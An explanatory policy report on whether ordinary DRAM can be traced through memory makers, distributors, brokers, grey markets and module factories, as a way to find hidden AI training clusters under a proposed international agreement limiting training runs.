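# Tracking DRAM through distributors, module makers and grey markets

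## Memory in AI hardware and the case for following it

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) is the working memory of computers, phones and the machines that train and run AI systems. It holds the data a processor is using, storing each bit as an electric charge that leaks away in a fraction of a second unless the chip refreshes it. Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of the world's supply, which passes through distributors, traders and assemblers to factories and shops almost everywhere. One kind, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), is inside most leading AI processors, and the United States has restricted its sale to China since December 2024. All other DRAM, called ordinary DRAM here, goes into nearly everything with a processor.

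Where ordinary DRAM ends up could matter to an international agreement on AI. If governments agreed to limit how large an AI model anyone may train, each would worry that another was training a larger one on a hidden cluster of AI hardware. Tracking the parts is one way to find such a cluster. If its builders could use ordinary DRAM instead of HBM, tracking HBM alone would not reveal the cluster.

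### What memory does in an AI accelerator

An AI accelerator is a processor built to do many multiplications at once. The best known are the graphics processors (GPUs) made by the US company NVIDIA. Training a model means adjusting its parameters, which are billions of numbers, over a huge stock of examples. The parameters and intermediate results are stored in memory beside the processor, which has to fetch them before it can do any arithmetic. The memory's capacity, in gigabytes, determines how much of a model fits on one accelerator, and its bandwidth, in gigabytes per second, determines how fast the data arrive. Grunewald and Akula (2026) point out in *High-Bandwidth Memory* that AI chips are often idle while they wait for data. In 1994 William Wulf and Sally McKee named the underlying problem the "memory wall": processors had been gaining speed much faster than memory.

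Bandwidth is simple to work out. Multiply the number of data lines by the bits each line carries per second, and divide by eight to get bytes. Typical figures for recent generations of the four main kinds of DRAM look like this:

| Kind | Main use | Unit | Lines × speed per line | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDR5 | computers and servers | one module | 64 × 6.4 Gbit/s | 51 GB/s |
| LPDDR5X | phones, laptops, some servers | one chip | 64 × 8.5 Gbit/s | 68 GB/s |
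| GDDR7 | graphics cards | one chip | 32 × 28 Gbit/s | 112 GB/s |
| HBM3 | AI accelerators | one stack | 1,024 × 6.4 Gbit/s | 819 GB/s |

A single line of HBM is no faster than a line of DDR5 and much slower than one of GDDR7. HBM's advantage comes entirely from having more lines, which its packaging makes possible. Ordinary DRAM chips sit apart from the processor and exchange signals with it across a circuit board, which has room for relatively few connections. To make HBM, a manufacturer stacks several pieces of memory silicon, joins them with tiny vertical connections through the silicon, and puts a control layer at the bottom. The stack then goes right beside the processor on a shared slice of silicon called an interposer. At that distance, a thousand lines will fit, and they draw less power. HBM is expensive, at half the production cost of an AI chip according to Grunewald and Akula,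 and three companies account for 97% of the wafers.

Packaging also determines how easy each kind of memory is to track. An HBM stack goes from its maker to one of the few plants that can mount it beside a processor. After that it moves as part of an accelerator, so tracking the accelerator also tracks the memory.

Ordinary DRAM goes through more stages. It starts as a die, a bare piece of silicon that the memory maker cuts from a wafer along with hundreds of identical ones. The maker tests the dies and seals one or several of them in a package with solder balls underneath to form a chip. Most DDR chips then go onto modules, small boards carrying several chips, which a user can plug into a socket and remove. Board makers usually solder GDDR and LPDDR chips directly onto the board of a graphics card, phone or laptop, without a module. By the end, the die is inside a product that another company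 made, labelled and sold.

### Accelerators that do without HBM

Grunewald and Akula note that every major maker of AI chips, including Huawei, now uses HBM. But some accelerators do without it. NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, a data-centre card from 2025, has 96 GB of GDDR7. Qualcomm's AI200, announced in October 2025, has 768 GB of LPDDR on each card. The H100, the NVIDIA processor that writers on verification use as their yardstick, has 80 GB of HBM. A builder who uses ordinary DRAM therefore gives up bandwidth rather than capacity. The GDDR7 card moves about 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with about 3.35 for the H100.

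How much the loss matters depends on the work. In September 2025 NVIDIA announced the Rubin CPX, an accelerator with 128 GB of GDDR7, for the first of the two phases of answering a user. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's new CPX GPU aims to change the game in AI inference* explains that a model first reads the whole prompt, which is limited by arithmetic, so cheaper memory is enough. It then writes its answer one token (roughly, one word fragment) at a time, which is limited by memory bandwidth and the links between chips, so HBM is worth its price. *Rubin CPX*, a page of technical notes on the accelerator, gives the same reason for the choice of GDDR7 and records that, at the announcement, NVIDIA planned to release the product at the end of 2026.

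All of this concerns running finished models, while the agreements in question limit training. Training is more like the reading phase, since the processor works on many tokens for each parameter it fetches. It also requires heavy traffic between accelerators, which GDDR cards are often poorly equipped for. A training cluster built on ordinary DRAM would very probably be slower and more wasteful than one built on HBM.

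That may not deter a state. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume an adversary willing to spend billions of dollars on a covert project, and they warn against treating what companies do to save money as the limit of what a government could do. They judge a 30% cost penalty for splitting a training run across twenty sites to be well within such a budget. The same reasoning applies to slower memory, up to some penalty that nobody in this literature has quantified. China also has a motive to use slower memory. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year*, describes a booming Chinese memory industry in which no company yet produces HBM in volume. China therefore has ordinary DRAM at home but would have to get much of its HBM from elsewhere.

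### What an agreement would have to verify

The most detailed text available is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit. It would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a processor carries out, and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Any group of AI chips with more computing power or accelerator memory than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be kept in a declared facility open to inspection.

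The cut-off is based on how long a group of chips would take to reach the banned level of 10^24 FLOP. At realistic efficiency, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A thousand would reach 10^24 in twelve days.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, reduce the task to detecting two violations: unauthorised training in known data centres, and data centres that should not exist at all. Hidden clusters are the second kind. The largest are easy to spot from their heat and electricity use, but smaller ones are harder to find. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to find sites of around 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could break the ban in under two weeks.

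Scher and Thiergart are more pessimistic about finding secret data centres. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They consider that too little to reveal the site, and several such sites could share one training run. They conclude that verification cannot rely mainly on such searches, and that inspectors should track the chips.

### What the proposals would track

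Following leading AI chips is feasible because, by Scher and Thiergart's count, fewer than twenty plants fabricate them. Under their proposal, inspectors would track each new chip from the plant until it reached a monitored data centre. Owners would enter their chips in a registry and update it with every sale. Scher and Thiergart think governments could have the registry working within a year. For chips already in circulation, the proposal relies on self-reporting, inspections and intelligence work.

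The draft treaty turns this into obligations. Each country would have 120 days to locate its covered clusters and submit a register of them, with serial numbers where the chips have them, and would have to update it at least every 90 days. Moving AI chips would require 14 days' notice and prior approval. Broken chips would stay on the register until their destruction is certified, and salvaging or reselling their components would need express permission. The proposal also calls for monitoring smuggling networks and the chip repair trade, and estimates that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

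Wasil and colleagues add customs data, which could show a surge of high-performance GPUs into a region whose declared facilities do not need them. They also list ways to evade this check, including making chips locally and using older ones.

None of this work sets out a way to track ordinary DRAM. Scher and Thiergart follow AI chips as US export rules define them. Wasil and colleagues give GPUs as their example for customs data, although their wider category of critical components could include memory. The draft treaty would monitor HBM fabrication, and inspectors are expected to recognise AI chips partly by their large HBM capacity, which accelerators that use GDDR or LPDDR lack. The treaty's 1,280 GB memory limit for clusters applies to any kind of DRAM, so two of Qualcomm's cards would exceed it, but the limit is for classifying clusters that inspectors have already found.

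One clause in the draft would probably cover current DRAM, apparently by accident. It defines "advanced computer chips" as those made on a 28-nanometre process or better, and would have the treaty body authorise and track sales of such chips to countries outside the agreement, even when they are not AI chips. But the draft leaves the same sales unrestricted between and within member countries, where the United States and China would suspect each other of building hidden clusters.

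There are decent reasons for the omission. Scher and colleagues regard operations per second as a better measure of danger than memory. An evader who gives up HBM still needs processors, which the treaty would track anyway. Most DRAM is also not used in AI systems. Scher and Thiergart doubt that it makes sense to track raw materials that are not specific enough to AI, and the same doubt applies to DRAM, which is found in every laptop.

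So the case for following ordinary DRAM depends on inspectors missing some processors, which could happen in several ways. Scher and Thiergart raise the possibility of pooling consumer gaming GPUs, which use GDDR, for a large training run, though they expect informants or intelligence agencies to notice. A state might also make processors in an undeclared plant but have no HBM to go with them. Smuggled H100s would still need servers, which use DDR modules. In each case, memory purchases would give inspectors a second way to find the hardware, provided they could tell suspicious purchases from the many innocent ones.

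### Diversion, end-use checks and custody records

A memory maker might sell a reel of DDR5 chips to a distributor, which sells the reel to a module maker. The module maker solders one of the chips onto a memory module and sells the module to a shop, where a customer buys it. Each company knows whom it bought from and whom it sold to, but the memory maker may know nothing about the shop.

Suppose the module maker had told the distributor that the chips were for desktop computers, then sold half the reel to a firm equipping a secret data centre. This is called diversion, which means that goods go to a user or a use other than the one declared. Diversion need not involve theft or forged documents, and the party that lies may be several sales removed from the chipmaker.

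An end-use check is an inquiry or visit to confirm who has the goods and what they are doing with them. Here an official might visit the module maker and ask to see the chips or the modules that contain them. Wasil and colleagues cite as a model Blue Lantern, the US State Department's programme for arms exports, whose staff check buyers before a licence is granted, between licensing and shipment, and after delivery. Each check covers one holder at one moment, and someone has to choose which holder to visit.

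A custody record documents each transfer of an item so that its holder is known at every stage. Scher and Thiergart propose one for AI chips, with firms documenting each transfer and each period in storage. For the DDR5 chip, it would join four separate sales into one history, from the memory maker to the retail customer. It would also require every seller to record its sales truthfully, and some way to tell this chip from the thousands like it. Scher and Thiergart caution that a determined adversary could defeat a basic serial number, even on processors that cost tens of thousands of dollars each.

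In the example, the chip's holder becomes unknown at the retail sale at the latest. This may happen much sooner if the distributor sells to a trader who keeps no records, or if a recycler removes the chip from its module and resells it. For each route ordinary DRAM takes, the question is at which step the holder becomes unknown, and whether anyone could recover that knowledge.

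## How makers sell DRAM: contracts, distributors and brokers

A few companies make almost all DRAM. *Who Makes DRAM?* (Sean, 2026) puts the combined share of Samsung, SK hynix and Micron at 88% of worldwide revenue, with CXMT of China and Nanya of Taiwan behind them. Each company records whom it bills for its chips. If the first buyers kept the chips, inspectors could locate most of the world's memory from these five companies' billing records.

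Many first buyers resell the chips, and how much the maker knows about those resales depends on the sales route. A large company can buy directly from the maker, while a smaller one usually buys from an authorised distributor, a reseller under contract to the maker. Brokers, who have no such contract, buy chips already sold through one of these routes and resell them to whoever needs them.

On the contract market, a maker and a regular customer agree on a price for a period, traditionally a month or a quarter. On the spot market, a buyer pays the day's price for stock the seller already has. Brokers trade on the spot market, as do many distributors and module makers.

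### Direct sales

Micron sells mainly through its own sales force, according to its *2025 10-K* (2025), the annual report it files with the US securities regulator. Its staff work with customers early in product design, and it keeps stock near some of its most important customers. Its ten largest customers brought in about half of its revenue in each of the three years to August 2025.

In a direct sale, ownership of the chips passes from the maker to the customer at a point set by the contract, usually shipment or delivery. The paperwork is the same as for any industrial sale: a purchase order, an invoice, a packing list with part numbers and quantities, and a customs declaration if the goods cross a border. The maker generally knows more than these papers contain, because a phone or server company tests a memory chip in its own design before adopting it. The maker therefore learns which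 product the chips are for and can judge whether an order fits that product's likely sales.

The customer can still do something else with the chips. A laptop brand may have its memory delivered to a contract manufacturer, which builds machines for several brands. If the laptops sell badly, one of the two companies will have spare chips, which it can resell. The DRAM maker has already been paid by then and may never hear of the resale.

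Micron also sells memory as wafers, before it is made into finished chips. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026), for the quarter to February 2026, lists wafers alongside components and modules. A module maker that buys wafers can package the memory itself, and Micron's name may then never appear on the chip.

### Authorised distributors

A factory that needs a few thousand chips a year is too small a customer to interest a memory maker's sales force. It buys from a distributor, which orders in bulk, holds stock, gives credit and delivers small lots.

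The distributor normally owns the stock in its warehouse, so this route produces two invoices, one from the maker to the distributor and one from the distributor to its customer. Under a consignment arrangement, the maker keeps ownership until the distributor finds a buyer. Micron also uses independent sales representatives, who never own the chips. They collect orders, Micron decides whether to accept them, and the chips go to the customer directly or through a distributor.

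A maker relies on the distributor to learn about the second sale. Chip distributors commonly send their suppliers point-of-sale reports listing customers and quantities. They have a financial reason to do this, because a maker that agrees to a lower price for a particular customer wants evidence that the chips went there before it pays the distributor the difference. The reports let a maker see one sale beyond its own, but it has to trust the distributor to fill them in accurately, and a listed customer may be a trader buying for someone else.

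Distributors also tend to sell chips from several makers, and Micron says its own distributors do. If a buyer ordered 90,000 chips through one distributor, split equally among Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, each maker's report would show an order for 30,000, and only the distributor would know the total.

It is uncertain how much DRAM is sold through distributors. Micron describes its sales channels but does not give a percentage for distributors. It does give a figure for its ten largest customers, but those could include a large distributor. *Forecast* (Yamaji, 2026), a study of chip distribution for the research firm Gartner, covers all semiconductors rather than DRAM alone, and its public summary gives only the direction of change.

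Even a small share sold through distributors would be a lot of memory. *美光电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese report on Micron's earnings call, gives the company's revenue for the year to early September 2026 as $133.2 billion. Each percentage point of that revenue is about $1.3 billion a year, counting flash storage as well as DRAM.

### Why brokers exist

Memory makers plan production months or years ahead, and buyers' needs change faster than that. Brokers live off the difference.

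Some of the brokers' stock is surplus. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK Hynix, and Micron work to block memory hoarding* reports that buyers stockpiled more memory than they needed during the pandemic. When their own sales fell, they used up the stockpiles instead of placing new orders. A company with memory it doesn't need can also recover some of what it spent by selling to a broker.

In a shortage, brokers have stock that makers cannot supply. Reuters' *The AI frenzy is driving a memory chip supply crisis* (2025) draws on interviews with almost 40 people, including 17 executives at chipmakers and distributors. Eva Wu, a sales manager at the Shenzhen component trader Polaris Mobility, told Reuters that distributors' quotes used to hold for a month but now expired within a day, or sometimes an hour. A seller in Beijing had hoarded 20,000 units of DDR4, the generation before DDR5, because she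 expected the price to keep rising.

Old types of memory are another source of business. Samsung told customers in May 2024 that it would end production of one type of DDR4 the following year, but later reversed the decision. In June 2025 Micron said it would stop shipping DDR4, and the equivalent memory for phones, within six to nine months. A Reuters source said CXMT had also ended most of its DDR4 production. A company whose medical scanner or factory controller accepts only DDR4 must then redesign the product or find someone who still has the chips.

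Small buyers also depend on brokers because the makers serve them last. In Nikkei Asia's *Rampant AI demand throws the memory chip market into turmoil*, an executive at a supplier says small and medium-sized companies are competing for memory with "deep-pocketed internet and tech giants". A company that can't buy from the makers can either stop production or pay what a broker charges.

A broker usually buys the chips outright, though some only introduce the two sides and take a commission. The customer receives the broker's invoice and packing list, and perhaps a test report, but seldom sees the earlier invoices, because they would show where the broker bought the chips and the customer could buy there directly next time. The maker has no part in the sale and usually does not know about it.

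An investigator with legal powers over every company in the chain could work through the invoices one seller at a time, but an invoice lists only a type of chip and a quantity, and thousands of reels match that description. If a broker buys the same part from three suppliers, mixes the stock and sells it to five customers, the invoices will not show which supplier's chips went to which customer.

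### Shenzhen, Hong Kong and the grey market

The best-known place to buy chips this way is Shenzhen, a manufacturing city in mainland China, on the border with Hong Kong. Traders in its Huaqiangbei district sell components from small counters, close to many of the factories that need them. Hong Kong charges no duty on electronics, which makes it a convenient place to buy goods from abroad and sell them to the mainland.

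Reuters found one such trade in California. Paul Coronado's company, Caramon, sells memory from retired data-centre servers. Coronado said intermediaries in Hong Kong were buying almost all of it for resale to Chinese clients. Caramon's monthly sales had risen from about $500,000 to between $800,000 and $900,000 since September 2025. A seller in this position can identify the intermediary and the destination country, but probably not the company that ends up with the memory.

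Reselling genuine chips is generally lawful. Traders call sales outside the maker's authorised channels the grey market. Such a sale may leave the buyer without a warranty, or put a distributor in breach of its contract, without breaking any law. Smuggling involves an offence at a border, such as hiding goods, misdescribing them to avoid tax, or exporting them without a required licence. Sending HBM to China without a US licence can be such an offence, but a reel of DDR4 for a Chinese television factory normally needs no licence.

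Lawful trade may be a harder problem for an international agreement than smuggling. An honest broker who never asks what a customer wants the chips for loses track of them as completely as a smuggler would. Customs officers have powers against smugglers, but they would have no offence to investigate if someone bought memory for a hidden cluster on the grey market, unless the agreement created one.

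### How the shortage changed the routes

The shortage of 2025 and 2026 began when memory makers moved production to HBM for AI accelerators while demand for ordinary DRAM was also rising. Reuters, citing the market-research firm TrendForce, reported that suppliers' average DRAM stocks fell from 13–17 weeks' worth in late 2024 to 2–4 weeks' worth in October 2025. That month, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta told Micron that they would take as much memory as it could deliver, whatever the price. Micron acknowledged in its February 2026 report that it was having to make supply choices that might affect some customers.

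The largest buyers responded by signing contracts for years ahead, which was new. In its 2025 annual report, Micron wrote that customers were generally reluctant to accept long-term contracts at fixed prices, and that under its long-term agreements the two sides renegotiated price and quantity from time to time. Less than a year later, Micron (2026) said that multi-year "Strategic Customer Agreements" made its future earnings more predictable.

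The new agreements are much more binding. S&P Global (2026) reports that the first set guaranteed Micron at least $100 billion in revenue. Customers backed them with $22 billion, about $18 billion in cash deposits and the rest in letters of credit (banks' promises to pay). The terms are "take-or-pay", so a customer that no longer wants the memory still has to pay for it. According to 鲍's report on the earnings call, Micron had signed 26 such agreements by the end of September 2026, worth about $150 billion, with some running to 2031. Customers had already committed to more than 75% of its output for 2027.

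The other makers are also signing multi-year deals. *Samsung signs five-year memory deals as chip shortage stretches to 2028* (Wang, 2026) reports that Samsung had agreements with five leading data-centre customers and was close to signing five more. *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026) describes agreements across the industry of three to five years, mostly with AI companies and cloud providers. According to *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026), much of the negotiation over 2027 supplies was complete by August 2026.

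This should make part of the trade easier to follow, because more of the output goes to a few very large companies under contracts that specify quantities years in advance, and an inspector would know whom to ask for purchase records. The headline percentages probably overstate the gain for ordinary DRAM, though. Micron's figure covers its whole output, including HBM and flash storage, and the 70% is an upper figure for memory capacity in general.

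Take-or-pay terms could also lead buyers to sell memory back to brokers. If demand for AI services fell in 2028, a cloud company might have to pay for DRAM it had no servers for, and selling the surplus would be an obvious way to limit the loss. The maker's records would still list a well-known company as the buyer, even though it no longer had the memory.

Buyers without an agreement have less to choose from. Han (2026), in *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*, expects the imbalance to worsen in 2027 as the makers sign more long-term deals. Wang (2026), in *Japanese distributor turns away new customers as DDR5 prices double*, reports that one distributor stopped taking new customers because it could not fully supply its existing ones. A buyer turned away there, whether a small electronics company or the front company of a secret data centre, has to look further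 from the maker, where the records are poorer.

Such a buyer would still find memory for sale. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026), from late June, describes contract prices for server memory rising while the spot market stayed sluggish. Spot buyers refused to pay more, sellers held stock back, and module makers accumulated memory that their own customers thought too expensive. Someone with a government's budget could have bought that memory, at a high price, without any relationship with Samsung or Micron. Burke, Williams and Thang (2026) report in *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* that they paid $1,060 for 128 GB of server-type memory in 2024 and found a third-party seller asking $6,800 for a similar set in 2026.

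Yamaji expects revenue through distributors and brokers to grow between 2024 and 2030, but more slowly than total chip sales, so their share will shrink. For example, if total sales double from $100 to $200 while sales through distributors and brokers rise from $30 to $50, their share falls from 30% to 25%. In memory, they could also handle fewer chips, because prices have risen so steeply. According to Burke and colleagues, the average price of a 32 GB set of DDR5 rose 363% in the year to September 2026, so a trader could double its revenue while selling fewer than half as many sets.

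TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) points out that large buyers rely less on the spot market as they sign long-term agreements. In theory, that makes a very large spot purchase more conspicuous, because fewer ordinary companies have a reason to make one. But a careful buyer would split the order among many brokers, none of whom would see anything unusual, so someone would have to add up the sales across brokers to notice it.

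### The makers' inquiries of 2026

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron had tightened their scrutiny of orders by January 2026, according to Nikkei Asia reporting relayed in TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Reportedly Rein In Orders to Curb Hoarding* (2026). The makers asked customers to disclose their end customers and order volumes, to make sure that the demand was genuine. An executive at a supplier of GPUs and servers, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Big three memory chip manufacturers policing customers to prevent hoarding*, said the makers wanted to know "who we will supply to, how much quantity", and whether those customers' demand was real. Each maker is making its inquiries separately.

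The makers' motive was commercial. Customers had overbooked during the pandemic years. By the end of 2022 memory sales had dropped by almost a third, prices collapsed, and the makers cut production through 2023. They did not want to build factories for demand that was partly hoarding and then face another slump.

These inquiries are the closest thing to an end-use check in the ordinary DRAM trade, and the makers introduced them without any treaty or law. The makers already collect names and quantities, which an inspector would want, but they do so to catch customers who order more than they need, such as one who orders 100,000 chips and needs 60,000. The operator of a hidden cluster who orders 100,000 chips will install all of them, so the demand is genuine. To pass, the operator needs only a believable account of who wants the memory. The questions in the published accounts do not cover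 where the chips will be installed or what the finished machines will do.

The maker's inquiries seem to reach only its customers' own customers. The executive's account covers only the companies that the supplier itself sells to, although TrendForce's phrase "end customers" might suggest that the inquiries go all the way to the user. For a server supplier, this may be enough, because its customer could be the operator of the data centre. This is the most useful case for an inspector, since a hidden cluster needs servers. A distributor's answer is much less informative, since it may give the maker only the name of a module maker and nothing about who buys the modules. The maker has no reason to question brokers further along, because they are not its customers.

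It is unclear whether anyone checks the answers. Tom's Hardware likens the inquiries to looking over customers' books, but the executive describes only questions. Neither outlet mentions warehouse visits, audits of sales records or a penalty for lying. A distributor also has a reason to be vague, because a maker that knows the distributor's best customers could start selling to them directly.

The makers could still catch some false answers by checking their own records. If two distributors both claim to be buying for the same phone company, and their orders add up to more memory than its phones could use, at least one of them is probably exaggerating. This wouldn't catch a buyer who places the same full order with Samsung, SK hynix and Micron and gives all three the same plausible explanation, because each maker sees only its own orders.

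Combining the three sets of answers would expose that trick, but competitors who share details of their customers and volumes risk breaking antitrust law. These companies have reason to be careful, because Samsung and Hynix (now SK hynix) both pleaded guilty in the United States in 2005 to fixing DRAM prices. A government or treaty body could collect the answers instead, without the makers seeing each other's.

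Makers can refuse to sell, which gives them a power that a government official with a questionnaire lacks. An employee of a memory maker told Nikkei that suppliers were giving less attention to smaller customers, especially those that had slashed orders when the market was weak. A distributor caught lying in 2026 would risk losing supplies it could not replace, so it has a strong reason to answer truthfully, at least about its immediate customers. The threat does not work on a Chinese buyer who can get enough DRAM from CXMT, which is not among the three companies making inquiries.

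The makers' power to insist on answers also depends on the shortage. Micron expects supply to be even tighter in 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026), and its chief executive told investors in September that no return to balance was in sight. But memory has gone from shortage to glut before, and Micron's annual report warns that heavy investment by Chinese companies could lead to oversupply. In a glut, makers would still want to know how much unsold stock their customers have, since that affects the customers' next orders. The makers would be competing for those orders, though, and a customer who disliked the questions could buy elsewhere. Brokers would also be selling surplus stock, so a hidden cluster could buy its memory cheaply just when the makers could no longer insist on answers.

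## What module makers and board makers do with memory chips

A distributor that answers a memory maker's questions truthfully may only be able to name the module maker that bought the chips. The module maker's factory builds the chips into a different product, with a new part number and often another company's brand. An investigator would need the factory's records to trace the chips further.

A module holds memory chips, a few parts that regulate power and, on server modules, a chip that relays commands. A common 16 GB DDR5 module for desktop computers has eight memory chips of 2 GB each. Assembly is quick and mostly automated, and at several points the factory has little commercial reason to record where a chip came from.

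### From purchase to sale

Module makers buy memory as finished chips, bare dies or whole wafers. Finished chips come with the best records. They arrive in trays or on reels labeled with the part number, quantity, date code and lot number, which identifies the production batch. The memory maker should be able to use the lot number to look up when it made the chips and which customer first bought them.

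Wafers have lot numbers too, and usually come with a wafer map, a file showing which dies passed the memory maker's tests. TechPowerUp lists a CXMT DDR5 die at 67 square millimetres, so a standard 300-millimetre wafer holds roughly 900. The module maker, or a packaging firm working for it, cuts up the wafer and packages the dies, and may keep a file linking each batch of packages to a wafer. Without that file, the outside of the chip may not show who made the die. Bare dies can be even harder to trace, because another company has already cut up the wafer and may not have passed on the map.

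Module makers sometimes buy memory chips from a trading company rather than a memory maker. The purchase invoice then names the trader, and the lot number may be the only remaining link to the plant that made the chips.

Testing comes next. Memory makers fully test the chips they sell under their own names, but they also sell cheaper ones that have passed only basic tests, often without the usual markings. The module maker finishes testing these by running them at different speeds, then sorts them so that the best go into fast gaming modules and the weaker ones into budget products. Sorting can put chips from several lots in the same tray. Unless someone logs the move, the lot number on the original label no longer describes what is in the tray.

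Some of the stock may be second-hand. TrendForce's *Tight Upstream Supply and Restocking Drive 2024 DRAM Module Revenue Growth* (2025) reports that some module makers cut costs in the second half of 2024 by buying more reballed server chips, which are used chips with fresh solder balls.

A machine then places the chips on circuit boards, which pass through an oven that melts the solder. Modern placement machines can log which reel was loaded when each board went through, so a factory can trace a module to one or two lots of chips. Makers of memory for cars and industrial machinery have good reason to keep these logs, since their customers may need to recall a faulty batch. Makers of desktop modules have less reason to, because they usually just replace a faulty module.

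The eight chips on a module normally come from one memory maker, because chips from different makers behave slightly differently. But modules sold under the same product number can contain Samsung chips one month and Micron chips the next. A sales record that lists only the product number would not show the change.

Each module also has a small separate memory that holds its serial presence detect (SPD) data, which a computer reads at start-up to learn the module's capacity and timings. In DDR5, the standard SPD fields include the module maker, the production date, the module's serial number and the company that made the DRAM. The module maker fills in all of these fields itself at the factory, and no standard field holds the chips' lot numbers.

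Finally, the factory labels and packs the module. On gaming products, a metal heat spreader may hide the chips completely. Some module makers also do white-label work, putting another company's brand on the product. The invoice lists product numbers and quantities. A careful maker also records which serial numbers it shipped to whom, so it can check warranty claims.

An inspector can use the memory maker's lot number to trace chips to the module factory, and the module's serial number to trace modules after they leave. Only the placement log or a similar record links the two numbers. If the factory never kept one, the inspector could learn that Samsung chips went into the factory in March and that modules went to a particular distributor in April, but not which chips were in which modules.

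### A few large firms and many small ones

TrendForce ranks independent module makers each year by DRAM revenue. *AI搶DRAM！模組市場營收狂飆59% Kingston 穩坐龍頭* (蘇, 2026) gives the ranking for 2025, and *Trendforce: DRAM-Modulmarkt wächst 2025 um 59 Prozent* (Fröhlich, 2026) reports the same totals. The dollar amounts below are each maker's share multiplied by total revenue.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $13.3 billion | $21.2 billion |
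| Kingston | 66% ($8.8 billion) | 62% ($13.1 billion) |
| Top five | 81% ($10.8 billion) | 77% ($16.3 billion) |
| All ranked companies | 83% (eight companies) | 81% (nine companies) |
| Everyone else | 17% ($2.3 billion) | 19% ($4.0 billion) |

These figures make an audit look practical. Kingston, a Californian company, takes more than three-fifths of the revenue. The second-largest company had only 5% in 2024, according to ChannelLife Australia's *Kingston tops global DRAM market with USD $13.3 billion revenue* (2025). Inspectors who examined nine companies' books would have covered about four-fifths of the trade. The figures also include white-label work, according to 辛's *连续23年领跑 金士顿稳居2025年内存模组供应商排行榜榜首* (2026), so an audit would not automatically miss modules sold under other brands.

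But someone buying for a hidden cluster can choose a supplier outside the nine ranked companies. The companies in sixth to ninth place together had about 4% of revenue in 2025, an average of 1% each. If the ranking is complete, every company below them has at most about 1%, so at least 19 companies share the remaining 19%. The real number is probably much higher. One company outside the ranking, Shenzhen Juhor Precision Technology, advertises capacity for about 200,000 modules a month.

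Juhor's advertised capacity is large for a little-known firm. Futuresource Consulting's *Worldwide DRAM channel market faces severe supply constraints* reports that distributors and resellers sold 15.3 million modules in the first quarter of 2026, a record low and 48% fewer than a year earlier. Three months of production at Juhor's advertised capacity would equal almost 4% of that total. The company may not run at capacity, and it may struggle to get chips in a shortage, but an inspector could not dismiss it as a small workshop.

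The ranking may also be incomplete. Ramaxel, a Chinese company, came third in 2025 after its revenue grew by 153%. The published shares imply that it had at least $200 million of revenue in 2024, or more than 1.5% of the market. The companies ranked sixth to eighth in 2024 had about 2% combined, so Ramaxel should have been in the top eight, but it was not listed. TrendForce may have changed its coverage or revised its estimates, but either way the 2024 ranking included a fairly large company in the "everyone else" row.

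Ramaxel also matters because, according to 蘇, it works with Chinese DRAM suppliers and cloud companies on server modules and is important to a supply chain that uses Chinese memory. Its sales ledger would probably be more useful than Kingston's for finding a hidden cluster in China, even though Kingston has a far larger share of world revenue. Inspecting that ledger under an agreement would require China's consent.

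Module makers are becoming more relevant to tracking DRAM. According to Fröhlich, they are putting more effort into industrial and server products, whose buyers can cope better with swings in memory prices. Gaming modules still made up 45% of the shipments Futuresource Consulting tracked in early 2026, but they had lost five percentage points of share in one quarter, mainly to server memory.

Even a complete audit of module makers would miss most DRAM. TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026) reports that memory makers' revenue was $53.58 billion in the last quarter of 2025, which implies about $95 billion for the second half of the year. Independent module makers' sales for the whole year were equal to 22% of that half-year figure, so their share of the year's DRAM was less than 22%. The memory makers assemble many modules in their own factories, and much DRAM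 never goes onto a module.

### Powev and the origin of its dies

Powev, a module maker in Shenzhen, appears in neither year's ranking. Its products show how hard it can be to tell from public information who made the memory in a module.

*Another Chinese DRAM Maker Breaks Into DDR5 Memory* (Mujtaba, 2026) reported in May 2026 that Powev's SINKER brand was mass-producing 64 GB server modules. The headline implied that China had gained another company able to fabricate DRAM, which would matter to an inspector because it would add a new source of memory to watch.

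The claim that Powev makes DRAM was almost certainly wrong. TrendForce's *China Memory Module Maker POWEV Advances DDR5 Push* (2026), published a day later, calls Powev a module maker and says it packages "original DRAM wafers". In the memory trade, "original" usually means made by a memory maker. Despite its title, Borecraft's *Chinese DRAM maker enters DDR5 mass production* also rejects the claim. The blog cites Powev's own "About" page, which describes the company as one of China's largest module manufacturers, able to package and test chips. Liu's *Chinese memory module makers ramp up production* adds that CXMT is widely regarded as the only Chinese DRAM maker to have reached mass production.

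Powev appears to buy its dies, but its product listings do not name the supplier. It sells one version in China and another abroad. Liu reports that the company has introduced SINKER modules said to use only Chinese components, which suggests that CXMT makes the dies. TechInsights has also found CXMT chips in modules from Gloway, another Powev brand. Borecraft guesses that the overseas version uses Korean or American dies. The US Defense Department listed CXMT as a Chinese military company in 2025, so foreign buyers may prefer to avoid its chips.

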